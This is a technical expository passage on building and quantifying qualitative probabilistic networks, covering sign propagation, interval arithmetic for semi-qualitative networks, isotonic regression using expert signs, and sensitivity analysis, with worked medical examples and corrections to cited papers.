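The remaining approach needs no extra information in advance. In *Pivotal Pruning*, Renooij and colleagues let the question marks arise, then look for the smallest piece of information that would remove them. The algorithm first discards everything that doesn't lie on a path between the observation and the variable of interest. It then searches for the pivot, the variable closest to the observation whose sign would settle the sign of interest.

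In the antibiotics example, a user who asks about dehydration gets a question mark. The pivot is diarrhoea, because the arrow from diarrhoea to dehydration has a plus, so the two must move in the same direction. Only two paths lead from antibiotics to diarrhoea, so the expert can settle both variables by judging whether antibiotics prevent more diarrhoea by curing typhoid than they cause by changing the gut bacteria. In the fragment with N, the expert would compare K's influence through L with its influence through M.

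Larger networks can require conditional answers. In an example with 13 variables, the pivot, C, receives a positive influence from I and a negative one from G, but the signs of I and G are unknown. If I and G have opposite signs, their influences on C agree and the expert doesn't need to compare them. If they have the same sign, the expert has to say which influence is stronger.

The procedure assumes that every arrow has a definite sign, so it can handle trade-offs but not influences whose direction changes. Its questions are harder to answer than a question about a single sign, because the expert has to compare the combined effects of two whole chains. The questions may also change with the observations. However, she only has to answer those that affect something the user wants to know.

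## Replacing signs with numbers in stages

An expert who says whether antibiotics prevent more diarrhoea than they cause is already comparing the sizes of two effects, so it may be simpler to ask her for probabilities. In 2002 Renooij and van der Gaag proposed doing this in stages, starting with a network of signs and replacing the signs with probability tables for a few related variables at a time. After each step, the model builder studies how the network behaves before asking for the next tables. A missing arrow is easiest to fix if the model builder finds it before the expert has filled in the table it affects.

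Partway through this process, the network is semi-qualitative. Some of its variables have full tables, and the others have a sign on every incoming arrow. To reason with this mixture, a program has to put signs and tables into a common form.

### Signs and tables as intervals

The common form is a range for the difference that a parent makes. The influence of A on B has the interval [p, q] if

p ≤ Pr(b | a, x) − Pr(b | not a, x) ≤ q

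for every setting x of B's other parents. A plus means only that this difference is never negative, and no difference between two probabilities can exceed 1, so a plus becomes [0, 1]:

| Sign | Interval |
|---|---|
| + | [0, 1] |
| − | [−1, 0] |
| 0 | [0, 0] |
| ? | [−1, 1] |

A probability table gives a narrower interval than a sign does. In the recovery example, treatment (A) raises the recovery rate by 0.2 or 0.4, depending on whether the patient has the second illness, so its interval is [0.2, 0.4]. The second illness (C) lowers the rate by 0.1 or 0.3, depending on whether the patient is treated, so its interval is [−0.3, −0.1].

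These intervals don't express an expert's uncertainty. Even if she is certain of all four recovery rates, the interval for treatment still runs from 0.2 to 0.4, because the effect differs between the two groups of patients. The rates also can't be worked out from the intervals, since both intervals would be the same if every rate were 30 percentage points lower.

### Combining intervals

Effects multiply along a chain, and the smallest and largest products come from the ends of the two intervals, so

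[p, q] × [r, s] = [smallest of pr, ps, qr and qs, largest of pr, ps, qr and qs].

The program has to check all four products of the endpoints because multiplying by a negative number reverses their order. For example, [0.2, 0.4] × [−0.3, −0.1] is [−0.12, −0.02].

Now suppose that A affects C directly and also through B. With any other parents held fixed, we can split the total effect into two parts:

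Pr(c | a) − Pr(c | not a) = D + [Pr(c | a, b) − Pr(c | a, not b)] × [Pr(b | a) − Pr(b | not a)].

D is the direct effect of A on C, averaged over the cases with and without b, weighted by how often each occurs when A is false. Both effects being averaged lie within the direct arrow's interval, [p, q], so D does too. The second part of the total, the effect through B, lies within the chain's interval, [r, s]. The total is therefore between p + r and q + s. The program limits both bounds to the range −1 to 1.

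These rules give the same results as the sign tables when applied to the four intervals for plain signs. For example, [0, 1] + [−1, 0] is [−1, 1], the interval for "?". The program can therefore use the sign propagation algorithm unchanged, with intervals in place of signs.

### Settling a trade-off

In the invented network of 14 variables, signs alone can't determine how observing B affects N, because K raises N through L and lowers it through M. Renooij and van der Gaag show how numbers settle this. In their example, the experts first give probabilities for A and B, and a probability for D comes from the literature, but N keeps its question mark. The experts then supply tables for C, K, L, M and N, which give these intervals:

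| Arrow | Interval |
|---|---|
| B → C | [0.7, 0.9] |
| C → K | 0.8 |
| K → L | 0.7 |
| K → M | −0.5 |
| L → N | [0.5, 0.8] |
| M → N | [0.3, 0.5] |

The program enters the observation of B as [1, 1] and multiplies its way down to N:

| Variable | Calculation | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| C | [1, 1] × [0.7, 0.9] | [0.7, 0.9] |
| K | [0.7, 0.9] × 0.8 | [0.56, 0.72] |
| L | [0.56, 0.72] × 0.7 | [0.39, 0.50] |
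| M | [0.56, 0.72] × −0.5 | [−0.36, −0.28] |
| N, through L | [0.39, 0.50] × [0.5, 0.8] | [0.20, 0.40] |
| N, through M | [−0.36, −0.28] × [0.3, 0.5] | [−0.18, −0.08] |
| N, in total | sum of the two | [0.02, 0.32] |

The interval for N is now positive, so observing B makes N more likely, but the margin is narrow. If the smallest effect of L on N were 0.45 instead of 0.5, the interval would extend just below zero and the sign would be a question mark again.

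One of the paper's ranges includes impossible values, though this doesn't change the conclusion. If M always adds at least 0.3 to the probability of N, then L can add at most 0.7, because together they can't raise the probability above 1. Reducing L's upper limit from 0.8 to 0.7 lowers the top of N's interval from 0.32 to 0.27 and leaves the bottom unchanged.

These intervals compare a world in which B is true with one in which it is false. To find how much the observation changes the probability of N from what it was before, the program multiplies by the probability that B was false. Here the paper contains a numerical slip. It gives A a probability of 0.4, and B a probability of 0.2 if A is true and 0.4 if it is false. The probability of B is then 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.32, but the paper goes on with 0.22. All its later figures fit a probability of 0.9 for A:

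| | If Pr(a) = 0.4 | If Pr(a) = 0.9 | In the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pr(b) | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Pr(a given b) | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Pr(a given not b) | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Effect of B on A | −0.22 | −0.10 | −0.1 |

With the stated 0.4, the multiplier is 0.68, and observing B raises the probability of N by between 1 and 22 percentage points.

### What the intervals leave out

Turning a table into intervals discards information that may be needed to settle a trade-off. Suppose that the treatment in the recovery example often caused the second illness, raising its probability from 0.1 to 0.9. The direct benefit of treatment lies in [0.2, 0.4], and its effect through the illness lies in 0.8 × [−0.3, −0.1] = [−0.24, −0.08]. The sum is [−0.04, 0.32], so the sign of the overall effect is ambiguous. The full tables show that treatment helps overall, because 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 63%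 of treated patients recover, compared with 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 49% of untreated ones. The interval method misses this because it combines the smallest benefit of treatment with the greatest harm from the illness, which occur in different groups of patients.

Liu and Wellman (2013), in *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, a reprint of a 1998 paper, use full numbers only where the signs fail. Their algorithm works as follows:

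1. Remove every variable that has no bearing on the question.
2. Try to answer the question with signs alone.
3. If the answer is a question mark, find where it arose and remove a variable there by summing over its values.
4. Work out the signs of the new, smaller network and return to step 2.

In the recovery example, removing the second illness leaves a table with two numbers, 0.63 for treated patients and 0.49 for untreated ones. Because the number for treated patients is higher, the arrow from treatment to recovery gets a plus, and the program can go back to reasoning with signs.

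Liu and Wellman tested this on random networks of ten variables, 10,000 for each setting, in which the influence of one variable on another had a definite sign. In sparse networks of yes/no variables, the algorithm found the sign after about 70% of the removals needed for a full calculation. In networks with nearly twice as many arrows, the figure was about 85%. The method therefore saves some computing, but it doesn't save the expert any work, since the networks had all their probabilities from the start. Liu and Wellman point out that if someone has to specify the exact model as a fallback, using signs no longer makes specification easier. They think this may be the main reason qualitative methods have seen little practical use.

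Staged quantification partly avoids that objection because it doesn't require all the tables. Renooij and van der Gaag use Liu and Wellman's method only on a part of the network that the experts have just quantified. In their example, H is still ambiguous after N has been settled, so the experts provide tables for F, G and H. The intervals still leave the sign ambiguous, but removing F shows that G makes H less likely, and the program passes this result on to I.

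The propagation step also loses information. If the program entered the observation of B as [0, 1], meaning a positive change of unknown size, every later interval would include zero. N would get [0, 0.40] through L and [−0.18, 0] through M, so the direction of its change would be ambiguous. Renooij and van der Gaag therefore enter [1, 1] and multiply by the real size of the change at the end.

A plain plus on an arrow causes the same problem. Suppose the experts had given tables for K, L, M and N but not for C, so that B → C was still [0, 1]. The interval for N would then be [−0.20, 0.45], even though the experts had supplied every number needed for the trade-off. Working out the effect of K on N first avoids this. That effect is 0.7 × [0.5, 0.8] − 0.5 × [0.3, 0.5] = [0.10, 0.41], and multiplying it by the non-negative effect of B on K can't make it negative. A model builder using this method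 should therefore enter an observation at K, where the two paths divide, as well as at B.

### Computing time

A sign can change at most twice, but an interval can change every time the program reaches the variable by another path. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Renooij and van der Gaag therefore propose capping the number of changes. When a variable reaches the cap, its interval becomes [0, 1], [−1, 0] or [−1, 1], depending on its sign, and can change at most once more. The results remain correct but become less precise. A cap of one would be equivalent to using plain signs, and the sign of N would again be "?".

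An exact answer is harder still, because the program has to find the smallest and largest effects across every set of tables that agrees with the signs. *Belief Updating and Learning in Semi-Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (2012) proves that this is harder in the worst case than calculating with either signs or a full set of numbers, given the usual assumptions about which problems are hard. The paper also treats the missing probabilities as unknowns in an optimisation problem, with the signs as constraints, and solves it for random networks of up to 150 variables.

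*Complexity of Inferences in Polytree-shaped Semi-Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (De Campos and Cozman, 2013) gives an exact method for yes/no networks in which no two variables are connected by more than one path. With a single observation, the method takes time proportional to the number of variables, but with several the problem becomes hard again. The method doesn't apply to the network with N, because K has two paths to N, or to any other network with that kind of trade-off.

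### Reasoning against the arrows

Because an influence can be stronger in one direction, Renooij and van der Gaag give each arrow a separate interval for reasoning backwards, from effect to cause. This interval starts as [0, 1] for a plus or [−1, 0] for a minus. Once both variables have probability tables, Bayes' theorem can narrow it.

They also propose a shortcut for a variable A that has no parents and only one child, B. If the probability of A is x and the influence is positive, they limit the effect of B on A to at most x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. This limit is wrong. If x is 0.5 and B always has the same value as A, then A is certain when B is true and impossible when B is false, so the effect is 1, twice the proposed maximum.

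The rule seems to use one quantity in place of another. If A has probability x, learning that B is true can raise that probability by at most 1 − x, and learning that B is false can lower it by at most x. But the interval on an arrow bounds the difference between the two resulting probabilities, which can be 1 for any x between 0 and 1, so knowing x alone doesn't narrow the interval. In the paper's example, D has a probability of 0.3, and the interval for the effect of C on D should stay at [0, 1] instead of shrinking to [0, 0.7]. This doesn't affect the result for N, but an interval that is too narrow can give a definite sign to a trade-off whose sign is undetermined.

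Carter (2022), in *A note on incorrect inferences in non-binary qualitative probabilistic networks*, shows that even the sign may differ between the two directions when variables have more than two values, as many in the oesophagus network do. Suppose a probe measures a temperature between 0 and 10 degrees. It is usually exact, but when it is faulty it shows a random value between 5 and 10. Higher temperatures make higher readings more likely, so the arrow from temperature to reading has a plus. But a reading of 4.9 means that the temperature is certainly 4.9, while a reading of 6 might come from a faulty probe when the true temperature is 2. The higher reading makes a temperature below 4 more likely, so there is no plus in the other direction.

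In the space shuttle model that Carter took this from, every definite sign that followed from a high reading has to become a question mark. He finds it unclear whether Renooij and van der Gaag meant their method for yes/no variables only, but that is the safe way to use it. He suggests recording only whether the temperature is above some critical level. Reducing four depths of tumour to two in the same way would lose detail.

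### Models of many similar objects

An ordinary Bayesian network describes one kind of case, such as a patient, whereas a probabilistic relational model describes several kinds of object and the relations between them. A program copies parts of the relational model to build a network for any given set of objects. Van der Gaag and Leray (2018), in *Qualitative Probabilistic Relational Models*, extend signs to relational models, aiming to quantify the models in stages later.

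They use a small invented example about restaurants. The quality of a restaurant's food affects a customer's satisfaction with a dinner there. Satisfaction and the customer's income affect the tip, and satisfaction also affects the restaurant's internet ranking. The expert gives signs for these four arrows once, and the program copies them for every restaurant, dinner and customer. Two restaurants, four dinners and two customers give 14 variables, not counting those the program adds to combine the diners' opinions.

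A ranking depends on all the dinners at a restaurant, however many there are, so the model needs a rule for combining their signs into one. Van der Gaag and Leray recommend rules that return a plus if any sign is a plus, or rules that return a minus if any sign is a minus. Other rules produce question marks.

Trade-offs reappear when observations conflict. If one customer leaves a large tip and another a small one at the same restaurant, the sign for the quality of its food is ambiguous ("?"). Numbers could resolve this, but the paper covers only signs and leaves the later stages to future work, beginning with a trial in animal ecology. A follow-up, *On Intercausal Interactions in Probabilistic Relational Models* (Renooij, van der Gaag and Leray, 2019), examines the interactions that arise between the copied objects.

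### Has anyone built a real network this way?

Nobody seems to have published an account of building a real network in these stages and measuring what it saved. Renooij and van der Gaag use an invented example and give no interview times. *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, Renooij's online overview of the field, lists three works on using signs to elicit probabilities, and all three describe methods.

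Quantifying in stages may not save time. An expert who completes every stage gives the signs as well as all the probabilities, so she saves time only if the early checks spare her from redoing tables or if the model is good enough to use before it is complete. A user who only wants to know whether B makes N more likely could stop after the tables for C, K, L, M and N. Someone who needs the probability of N itself also needs the table of every variable that leads to it. The oesophagus network had to give a probability for each stage of cancer, so it would have needed all the tables for the variables that determine the cancer's stage.

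Van Kouwen (2003) tried part of this approach in *Kwalitatieve modellen voor interactieve milieubeleidsadvisering*, a thesis on qualitative models for environmental policy, by building a sign network with five experts at the Dutch national institute for public health and the environment. The signs fitted most of what the experts knew, apart from a few influences that ran in both directions. The strengths of the influences didn't fit, because the experts described how much one thing rises when another rises by a given amount, while strengths in the network are defined by differences in probability. Van Kouwen assumed that a greater chance of an increase goes with a larger increase. The experts found the model's results reasonable, including the strengths. A staged method would run into the same mismatch when it moved from signs to probability tables, and the model builder would first have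 to define what counts as a rise.

In *Interactive Problem Structuring with ICZM Stakeholders*, van Kouwen, Dieperink and colleagues (2007) tried a sign program called Quasta in two workshops on managing coasts. Eleven people, including scientists, officials and members of fishing communities, discussed restricted fishing areas in Chile, and eight people in the Netherlands discussed the Dutch coast in 2080. The participants built the graph together and watched the program work out the effects of possible measures. Questionnaires and interviews afterwards suggested that this helped them see where they lacked numbers. In a related paper, *Improving Environmental Decision-making*, van Kouwen, Dieperink and colleagues propose using the program to choose which parts of a problem to model with numbers. That is a plausible use of the first stage, but the workshops did not reach the numerical stage.

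*A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) describes a different way to move from words to numbers, used to build a network for robots that assess injured people. Engineers interviewed three emergency medicine experts and translated statements such as "a lower extremity amputation almost always causes severe hemorrhage" into draft probabilities. They then showed the experts the whole model and adjusted the tables by hand in response to their criticism. The experts had to supply almost no numbers, but they did not see the model until the engineers had drafted both the graph and its tables.

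## Using signs to restrict the numbers

In the staged method, a sign stands in for a probability table until the expert supplies one. Signs can also help narrow down the numbers, because each sign rules out some of the tables a variable could have. A program can combine the signs with any numbers the expert gives and work out which values remain possible. It can also use signs to correct unreliable estimates based on too few records.

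### One form for every statement

Druzdzel and van der Gaag translate everything an expert says into equations and inequalities about the joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of the variables' values. For A → B, with two yes/no variables, there are four combinations:

- x₁ = Pr(a and b)
- x₂ = Pr(a and not b)
- x₃ = Pr(not a and b)
- x₄ = Pr(not a and not b)

None of these can be negative, and they must add up to 1. Every further statement adds a restriction:

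| Statement | Restriction |
|---|---|
| Pr(b) = 0.7 | x₁ + x₃ = 0.7 |
| Pr(b given a) = 0.9 | x₁ = 0.9 × (x₁ + x₂) |
| Pr(b given a) is between 0.8 and 0.95 | 0.8 × (x₁ + x₂) ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.95 × (x₁ + x₂) |
| plus on A → B | x₁x₄ ≥ x₂x₃ |

The last restriction comes from requiring x₁/(x₁ + x₂) to be at least x₃/(x₃ + x₄) and multiplying out. The HIV network has four yes/no variables and therefore 16 unknowns, eight of which must add up to the infection rate of 0.005. Druzdzel and van der Gaag print one of the inequalities for needle sharing the wrong way round, so that it implies sharing needles protects against infection.

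### Drawing distributions at random

The program then draws joint distributions at random and keeps those that satisfy every statement. For any unknown probability, it records the value in each distribution it kept. These values form a second-order distribution, which shows how likely each value of that probability is.

For the HIV network, Druzdzel and van der Gaag used four statements: everyone who uses a condom has intercourse, intercourse is more common than needle sharing, infection is more likely among people who share needles than among people who have intercourse, and between 10% and 25% of infected people have shared needles. They collected 10,000 distributions consistent with these statements and plotted two probabilities that the statements don't mention directly. One was the probability of infection for someone who shares needles and has intercourse without a condom. Its values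 ranged from 0 to 1, so upper and lower bounds alone would have been uninformative, but the histogram showed the expert which values were more common.

The method needs a lot of computing. A network of 40 yes/no variables has about a trillion unknowns, so Druzdzel and van der Gaag split the network into small overlapping groups and sample each group separately. Each variable shares at least one group with all its parents. The program may also have to discard a huge number of draws. To discard fewer, they first calculate bounds on each unknown by linear programming, which only handles problems where unknowns are added together or multiplied by fixed numbers. The signs involve products of unknowns, so they can't contribute to these bounds.

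If the expert's statements contradict each other, no distribution satisfies them all and the program never finds a match. This would happen with the recovery rates of 0.6 and 0.9 for two groups of treated patients and 0.95 for both groups together. The contradiction may also come from two experts who disagree. But finding no matches doesn't prove a contradiction, since compatible statements may be hard to satisfy by chance. Linear programming can determine whether the three recovery rates contradict each other, because none of them involves a product of unknowns.

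Signs alone can never contradict each other. A table with the same probability in every row satisfies any combination of pluses, minuses, zeros and synergies, because they all allow equality. Checking for contradictions can therefore reveal a wrong sign only if the expert has also given numbers or strict comparisons.

### What a plus sign says about a probability

The simplest case is a single arrow, A → B, with a plus sign and no numbers. Let p be Pr(b given a) and q be Pr(b given not a). If all pairs of values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the plus sign rules out the half in which p is smaller than q. For any p, the remaining values of q run from 0 to p, so more pairs remain when p is larger. The density of p is therefore 2p and its mean is 2/3. Its central 90% range runs from √0.05 to √0.95, or about 0.22 to 0.97, compared with 0.05 to 0.95 without the sign.

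If the expert also says that q is 0.2, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 1, with a mean of 0.6. The plus sign is equally consistent with a treatment that raises recovery from 20% to 21% and one that raises it to 100%.

Yet signs rule out nearly all possible tables when a variable has several parents. With two yes/no parents, the four probabilities can fall in 24 different orders, and only two agree with both signs. *Counterexamples to conjectures about Subset Takeaway and counting linear extensions* (2017) lists the number of permitted orders for larger sets. Dividing by the number of possible orders gives the share of random tables that satisfy all the signs:

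| Yes/no parents | Random tables that satisfy every sign | Average of the lowest row | Average of the highest row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 in 12 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1 in 840 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 1 in 12 million | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 1 in 18 quadrillion | 0.03 | 0.97 |

A program that draws tables at random and keeps those that match the signs would need about 8.4 million draws to collect 10,000 tables for a variable with three parents. The tables it keeps share the row order the signs require, but their probabilities still vary widely. With two parents, for example, the 90% range for either middle row is about 0.14 to 0.86.

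### Are all compatible distributions equally likely?

The last two columns of the table show a problem. If an expert gives five signs and no numbers, the program reports an average recovery rate of 97% for patients with every favourable condition. Nothing she said supports this figure. It results from the assumption that all compatible distributions are equally likely, which spreads the 32 rows across the whole scale.

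"Equally likely" can also mean different things. Suppose we draw q first and then draw p from the values between q and 1, with all values equally likely in each draw. This seems just as neutral as drawing pairs and discarding those where p is less than q, but the mean of p is 0.75 instead of 0.67. Druzdzel and van der Gaag point out that a decision depends only on the mean of an uncertain probability, so this difference could change the decision.

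The answer even depends on how many variables the model has. If infection is the only variable, drawing distributions at random makes every infection rate equally likely. With the HIV network's 16 combinations, random distributions have an average infection rate of 50% and a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Fewer than one in a trillion have a rate below 1%, although the real rate is 0.5%. The example with 10,000 samples left out the real rate, so the program had no information that infection is rare.

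Maximum entropy, another neutral rule, doesn't solve the problem. It chooses the most evenly spread distribution that fits the statements, but *Measure Selection* (2013) notes that its results depend on how the model builder represents the situation. If a variable has the values "ill" and "well" and we know nothing else, maximum entropy gives illness a probability of 1/2. If we divide "ill" into "mildly ill" and "severely ill", the probability of being ill becomes 2/3. More generally, Halpern and Koller prove in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* that a method that ignores irrelevant information and never depends on the representation yields essentially no conclusions beyond what follows logically from the statements.

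The sampled distributions are therefore best used to prompt the expert. An expert who sees an average recovery rate of 97% may object and supply the missing number.

### Ranges instead of averages

The alternative is to report only what follows from the statements, which is usually a range. In the recovery example, suppose the expert has given every number except the recovery rate of treated patients with a second illness. These patients make up 24% of the total, and the other three groups contribute 0.598 to the overall recovery rate. Without signs, the missing rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall rate lies between 0.598 and 0.838. The plus for treatment means the missing rate is at least 0.4, the rate for untreated patients with the illness. The minus for the illness means it is at most 0.9, the rate for treated patients without the illness. The overall rate then lies between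 0.694 and 0.814. The two signs halve the width of the range, which still contains the rate from the full table, 0.742.

This calculation is easy because only one number is missing. When the tables of several variables are incomplete, the answer contains products of unknowns, and finding its smallest and largest values is a multilinear programming problem. *Belief Updating and Learning in Semi-Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* breaks the calculation into small steps, each with its own intermediate unknowns. In an example with six variables, one expression with 48 products of five or six factors becomes a set of equations with 36 products of two factors. The solver then replaces each product with a new unknown to get a linear program, whose solution bounds the true answer. It divides the ranges of the unknowns and solves again until the bounds are tight.

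### Correcting estimates from a few patients

Signs can do more when there are some records. Feelders and van der Gaag use the network in which a brain tumour and a raised blood calcium level both make coma more likely. They imagine a sample of 50 patients:

| Brain tumour | Raised calcium | Patients in a coma | Estimate from the records | Estimate with the signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.875 |
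| no | yes | 13 of 14 | 0.93 | 0.875 |
| yes | no | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| no | no | 1 of 32 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

According to the records, a tumour lowers the risk of coma from 93% to 50% in patients with raised calcium. No doctor would trust a network that gave these probabilities, and the 50% comes from only two patients. The plus sign for the tumour requires the estimate with a tumour (first row) to be at least as high as the estimate without one (second row). The program therefore pools the two groups and gives both the estimate 14/16, or 0.875. The other two rows already agree with the signs and keep their estimates.

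This procedure is called isotonic regression. It finds the values f that satisfy the order and minimise

Σ n × (f − r)²,

where n is the number of patients in a row and r is the share of them with the effect. For a yes/no effect, these values are also the ones that make the records most probable among all tables that agree with the signs. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) notes that the solution always divides the observations into blocks and gives each block its own average, whether the order is complete or, as with signs, only partial. The technique is still in use for other problems too. *Latent Order Bandits* (2026), for instance, applies it to programs that learn which option to choose when they know how the options rank.

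With several parents, more than two rows may have to share an average. Feelders and van der Gaag's algorithm searches through every group of rows that could form the lowest block. There are 7,580 such groups for five parents, about 7.8 million for six and 2.4 trillion for seven, so six parents is the practical limit. *A new Parameter Learning Method for Bayesian Networks with Qualitative Influences* (Feelders, 2012) avoids this search by pooling along one parent at a time and repeating until the estimates converge. It also handles effects with more than two values.

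The expert may still reject the pooled estimates, because they imply that patients with raised calcium have the same risk with or without a tumour. If she says that a tumour raises the risk by at least 10 percentage points, the estimates become 0.914 with a tumour and 0.814 without. She has to give a number for this, but Feelders and van der Gaag suggest asking for one only when pooling produces an equality the expert rejects.

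Rows without any patients are harder to estimate. If the next row up has an estimate of 0.4, every value from 0 to 0.4 fits the records and the signs equally well, and the algorithm uses 0.4. An expert can fill this gap by describing her experience as imaginary patients. For example, if the records show the effect in 3 of 5 patients and she considers her own experience equivalent to seeing it in 1 of 5, the algorithm starts from 4 of 10 and then applies the signs.

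### How many patients a sign is worth

Feelders and van der Gaag tested the method on the brain tumour network and on a simplified version of the oesophagus network with 40 yes/no variables and 95 probabilities. They treated each network's probabilities as the truth, drew 100 samples of each size from it and estimated the probabilities again. The table shows the average distance between the estimated and the true network, measured with the same formula as I(s, p) in Cooke's calibration score:

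| Patients | Tumour network, no signs | With signs | With signs and exceptions | Oesophagus network, no signs | With signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2149 | 0.1891 | 0.1814 | – | – |
| 50 | 0.1286 | 0.1162 | 0.1066 | 0.5247 | 0.5044 |
| 150 | 0.0481 | 0.0442 | 0.0400 | 0.2005 | 0.1919 |
| 500 | 0.0132 | 0.0123 | 0.0115 | 0.0665 | 0.0640 |
| 1,500 | 0.0043 | 0.0041 | 0.0036 | 0.0225 | 0.0219 |

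The exceptions are context-specific zeros. In this version of the network, a tumour and raised calcium each have no effect on the risk of coma when the other is present.

Signs always reduced the error, but not by much. The reduction was 12% for the tumour network with 20 patients and about 4% for the oesophagus network with 50. Doubling the oesophagus sample to 100 patients reduced the error by 45%. Judging by how fast the error falls as the sample grows, the signs helped as much as adding three or four patients in the tumour network and two or three in the oesophagus network. These results are a best case, because the researchers made sure that the signs agreed with the true probabilities. The better argument for the method is that, in the finished network, a tumour never makes coma less likely.

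Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich (2012), in *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints*, used real data and signs that could be wrong. They drew networks for five public datasets and gave every arrow a sign from common knowledge or earlier publications, without looking at the data. They then trained the networks on between 1 and 50 cases and tested how well they classified new ones. Signs improved accuracy mainly when there were fewer than ten training cases. They dropped five other datasets because some variables had 8 to 11 parents, which made the calculation too difficult, so the results don't cover the large tables for which experts most need help.

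### When a sign is wrong

One of the five datasets concerned survival after breast cancer surgery. Altendorf and colleagues expected survival to fall with age and with the number of affected lymph nodes, and to rise with the year of the operation. Their network did badly, and at sample sizes up to 50 it did worse than always predicting the most common outcome. They then examined the data and found that both young and old patients had a high chance of surviving, so their signs and their graph were clearly wrong. Feelders found another wrong sign for a diabetes dataset that Altendorf and colleagues had also used. The number of pregnancies was supposed to have a positive influence on body-mass index, but the full dataset contradicted this.

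To test the effect of wrong signs, Feelders simulated a three-valued variable with two three-valued parents, using between 5 and 100 cases for each of the nine rows. In one experiment he reversed both signs. The estimates were still better than those made without signs, and with few cases their error appeared smaller than with the correct signs. This is because wrong signs conflict with the records more often, so the program pools more rows, and averaging reduces the random error in small samples.

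Feelders then smoothed every method's estimates by adding one imaginary case to each cell. Correct signs now helped more than reversed signs, and reversed signs helped only with 5 or 10 cases per row. When the true influences were strong, reversed signs did worse than no signs even in small samples. Part of the benefit of signs in small samples therefore comes from averaging and would appear with almost any signs. Feelders and van der Gaag's samples of 20 patients, which had similar smoothing, are better evidence that correct signs have a benefit beyond averaging.

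More records don't correct a wrong sign. Suppose that 18 of 20 treated patients recover and 10 of 20 untreated ones do, but the expert has given treatment a minus sign. The program pools the groups and estimates a recovery rate of 28/40, or 70%, for both. It would give the same estimate with 2,000 patients and the same rates. The wrong sign therefore removes a large effect from the estimates. It can reverse the effect only if the model builder requires a minimum difference between the rows, as Altendorf and colleagues did in some of their tests. Networks with such margins improved more slowly as the samples grew.

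### Signs that data can overrule

*Belief Updating and Learning in Semi-Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* also objects to using signs as fixed limits and proposes applying them only to the expert's starting beliefs. The expert's knowledge counts as a small number of imaginary cases, for example two, and the signs restrict how those cases may be distributed. If 3 of 6 real patients have the effect, the estimate lies between 3/8 and 5/8, depending on how the imaginary cases are distributed. With 300 of 600, it lies between 0.498 and 0.502, so the records soon outweigh a wrong sign. The drawback is that every estimate is a range, which the program has to carry through all later calculations.

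Another option is to allow for the expert being wrong. *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2025) does this for the graph, using a simulated expert who is right 90% of the time. Choosing questions for the information they would provide led to better graphs than choosing them at random. The same approach works for signs. If we give the minus sign for treatment a 90% probability of being correct and otherwise consider all recovery rates equally likely, the data from the 40 patients in the example reduce that probability to about 3%.

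*A Unified Framework for Human-Allied Learning of Probabilistic Circuits* (Karanam, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) uses a penalty instead. A probabilistic circuit represents a distribution as a network of sums and products. The program first fits the circuit to the data alone, then penalises each violated statement, increasing the penalty until no violations remain or it runs out of attempts. If the expert's statements are inconsistent, the program produces a circuit that comes close to satisfying them. In data on 3,657 pregnant women, six risk factors for gestational diabetes had a plus and physical activity had a minus. With these signs, the log-likelihood of new cases, which is higher when the model gives them a higher probability, rose from −14,574 to −7,288.

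A gain this large suggests that the circuit had badly overfitted the data without the signs, and Feelders' experiment shows that even wrong signs can reduce overfitting. Karanam and colleagues found that performance held up when they corrupted up to 40% of the expert's advice, but that advice concerned symmetries in images, so their test doesn't show how much the gain depends on the signs being right. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) examines a different problem, estimating a model's risk when the population changes. In its simulations, a general-purpose order made the estimates less overcautious, but only a well-chosen order came close to the ideal result.

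Signs can also come from data instead of an expert. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Explainable Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, Singh, Tenali and colleagues (2026) had a language model draw a graph linking cognitive impairment to speech features, such as words spoken per second. They estimated the graph's probabilities from 162 recordings of verbal fluency tests, then derived the signs from the finished network.

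These signs mean something weaker than Wellman's. They describe only the average effect over all the other variables, which can be the opposite of the effect within every group. Singh and colleagues also divided each feature into high and low. With two values on each side, every feature gets a plus or a minus unless there is an exact tie, so even pure noise would produce signs. A model builder who used these signs to restrict every row of a table would be assuming much more than the recordings show.

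## Finding which numbers matter and whether the model behaves sensibly

The oesophagus team accepted rough answers at first because it planned a sensitivity analysis, which varies an input probability to see how much the model's answer changes. Coupé, van der Gaag and Habbema (2000), in *Sensitivity analysis*, built a whole elicitation procedure on this idea:

1. The experts quickly estimate every probability and give a plausible interval for each, a range that they are fairly sure contains the true value.
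2. The model builder varies each estimate within its interval and records how far the answer moves.
3. For the inputs that move the answer most, she checks whether a better source exists, such as a panel of experts, a slower elicitation method or new data.
4. She drops the inputs for which better numbers would cost more than they are worth, gets new estimates for the rest, and returns to step 2.

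The modeller stops refining the numbers when the network performs well enough, when further work costs too much, or when nobody has more knowledge to add. The intervals should be wider than the experts' first instinct, because too narrow an interval makes an input look unimportant in step 2.

### A worked example

Suppose that a disease affects 10% of patients. Of those who have it, 90% show a certain symptom, as do 5% of those who don't. If a means that the patient has the disease and b that she has the symptom,

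Pr(a | b) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.09 / 0.135 = 0.67.

Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Probability of disease given the symptom |
|---|---|
| none | 0.67 |
| symptom rate in ill patients from 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.53 |
| symptom rate in healthy patients from 0.05 to 0.01 | 0.91 |
| frequency of the disease from 0.1 to 0.05 | 0.49 |

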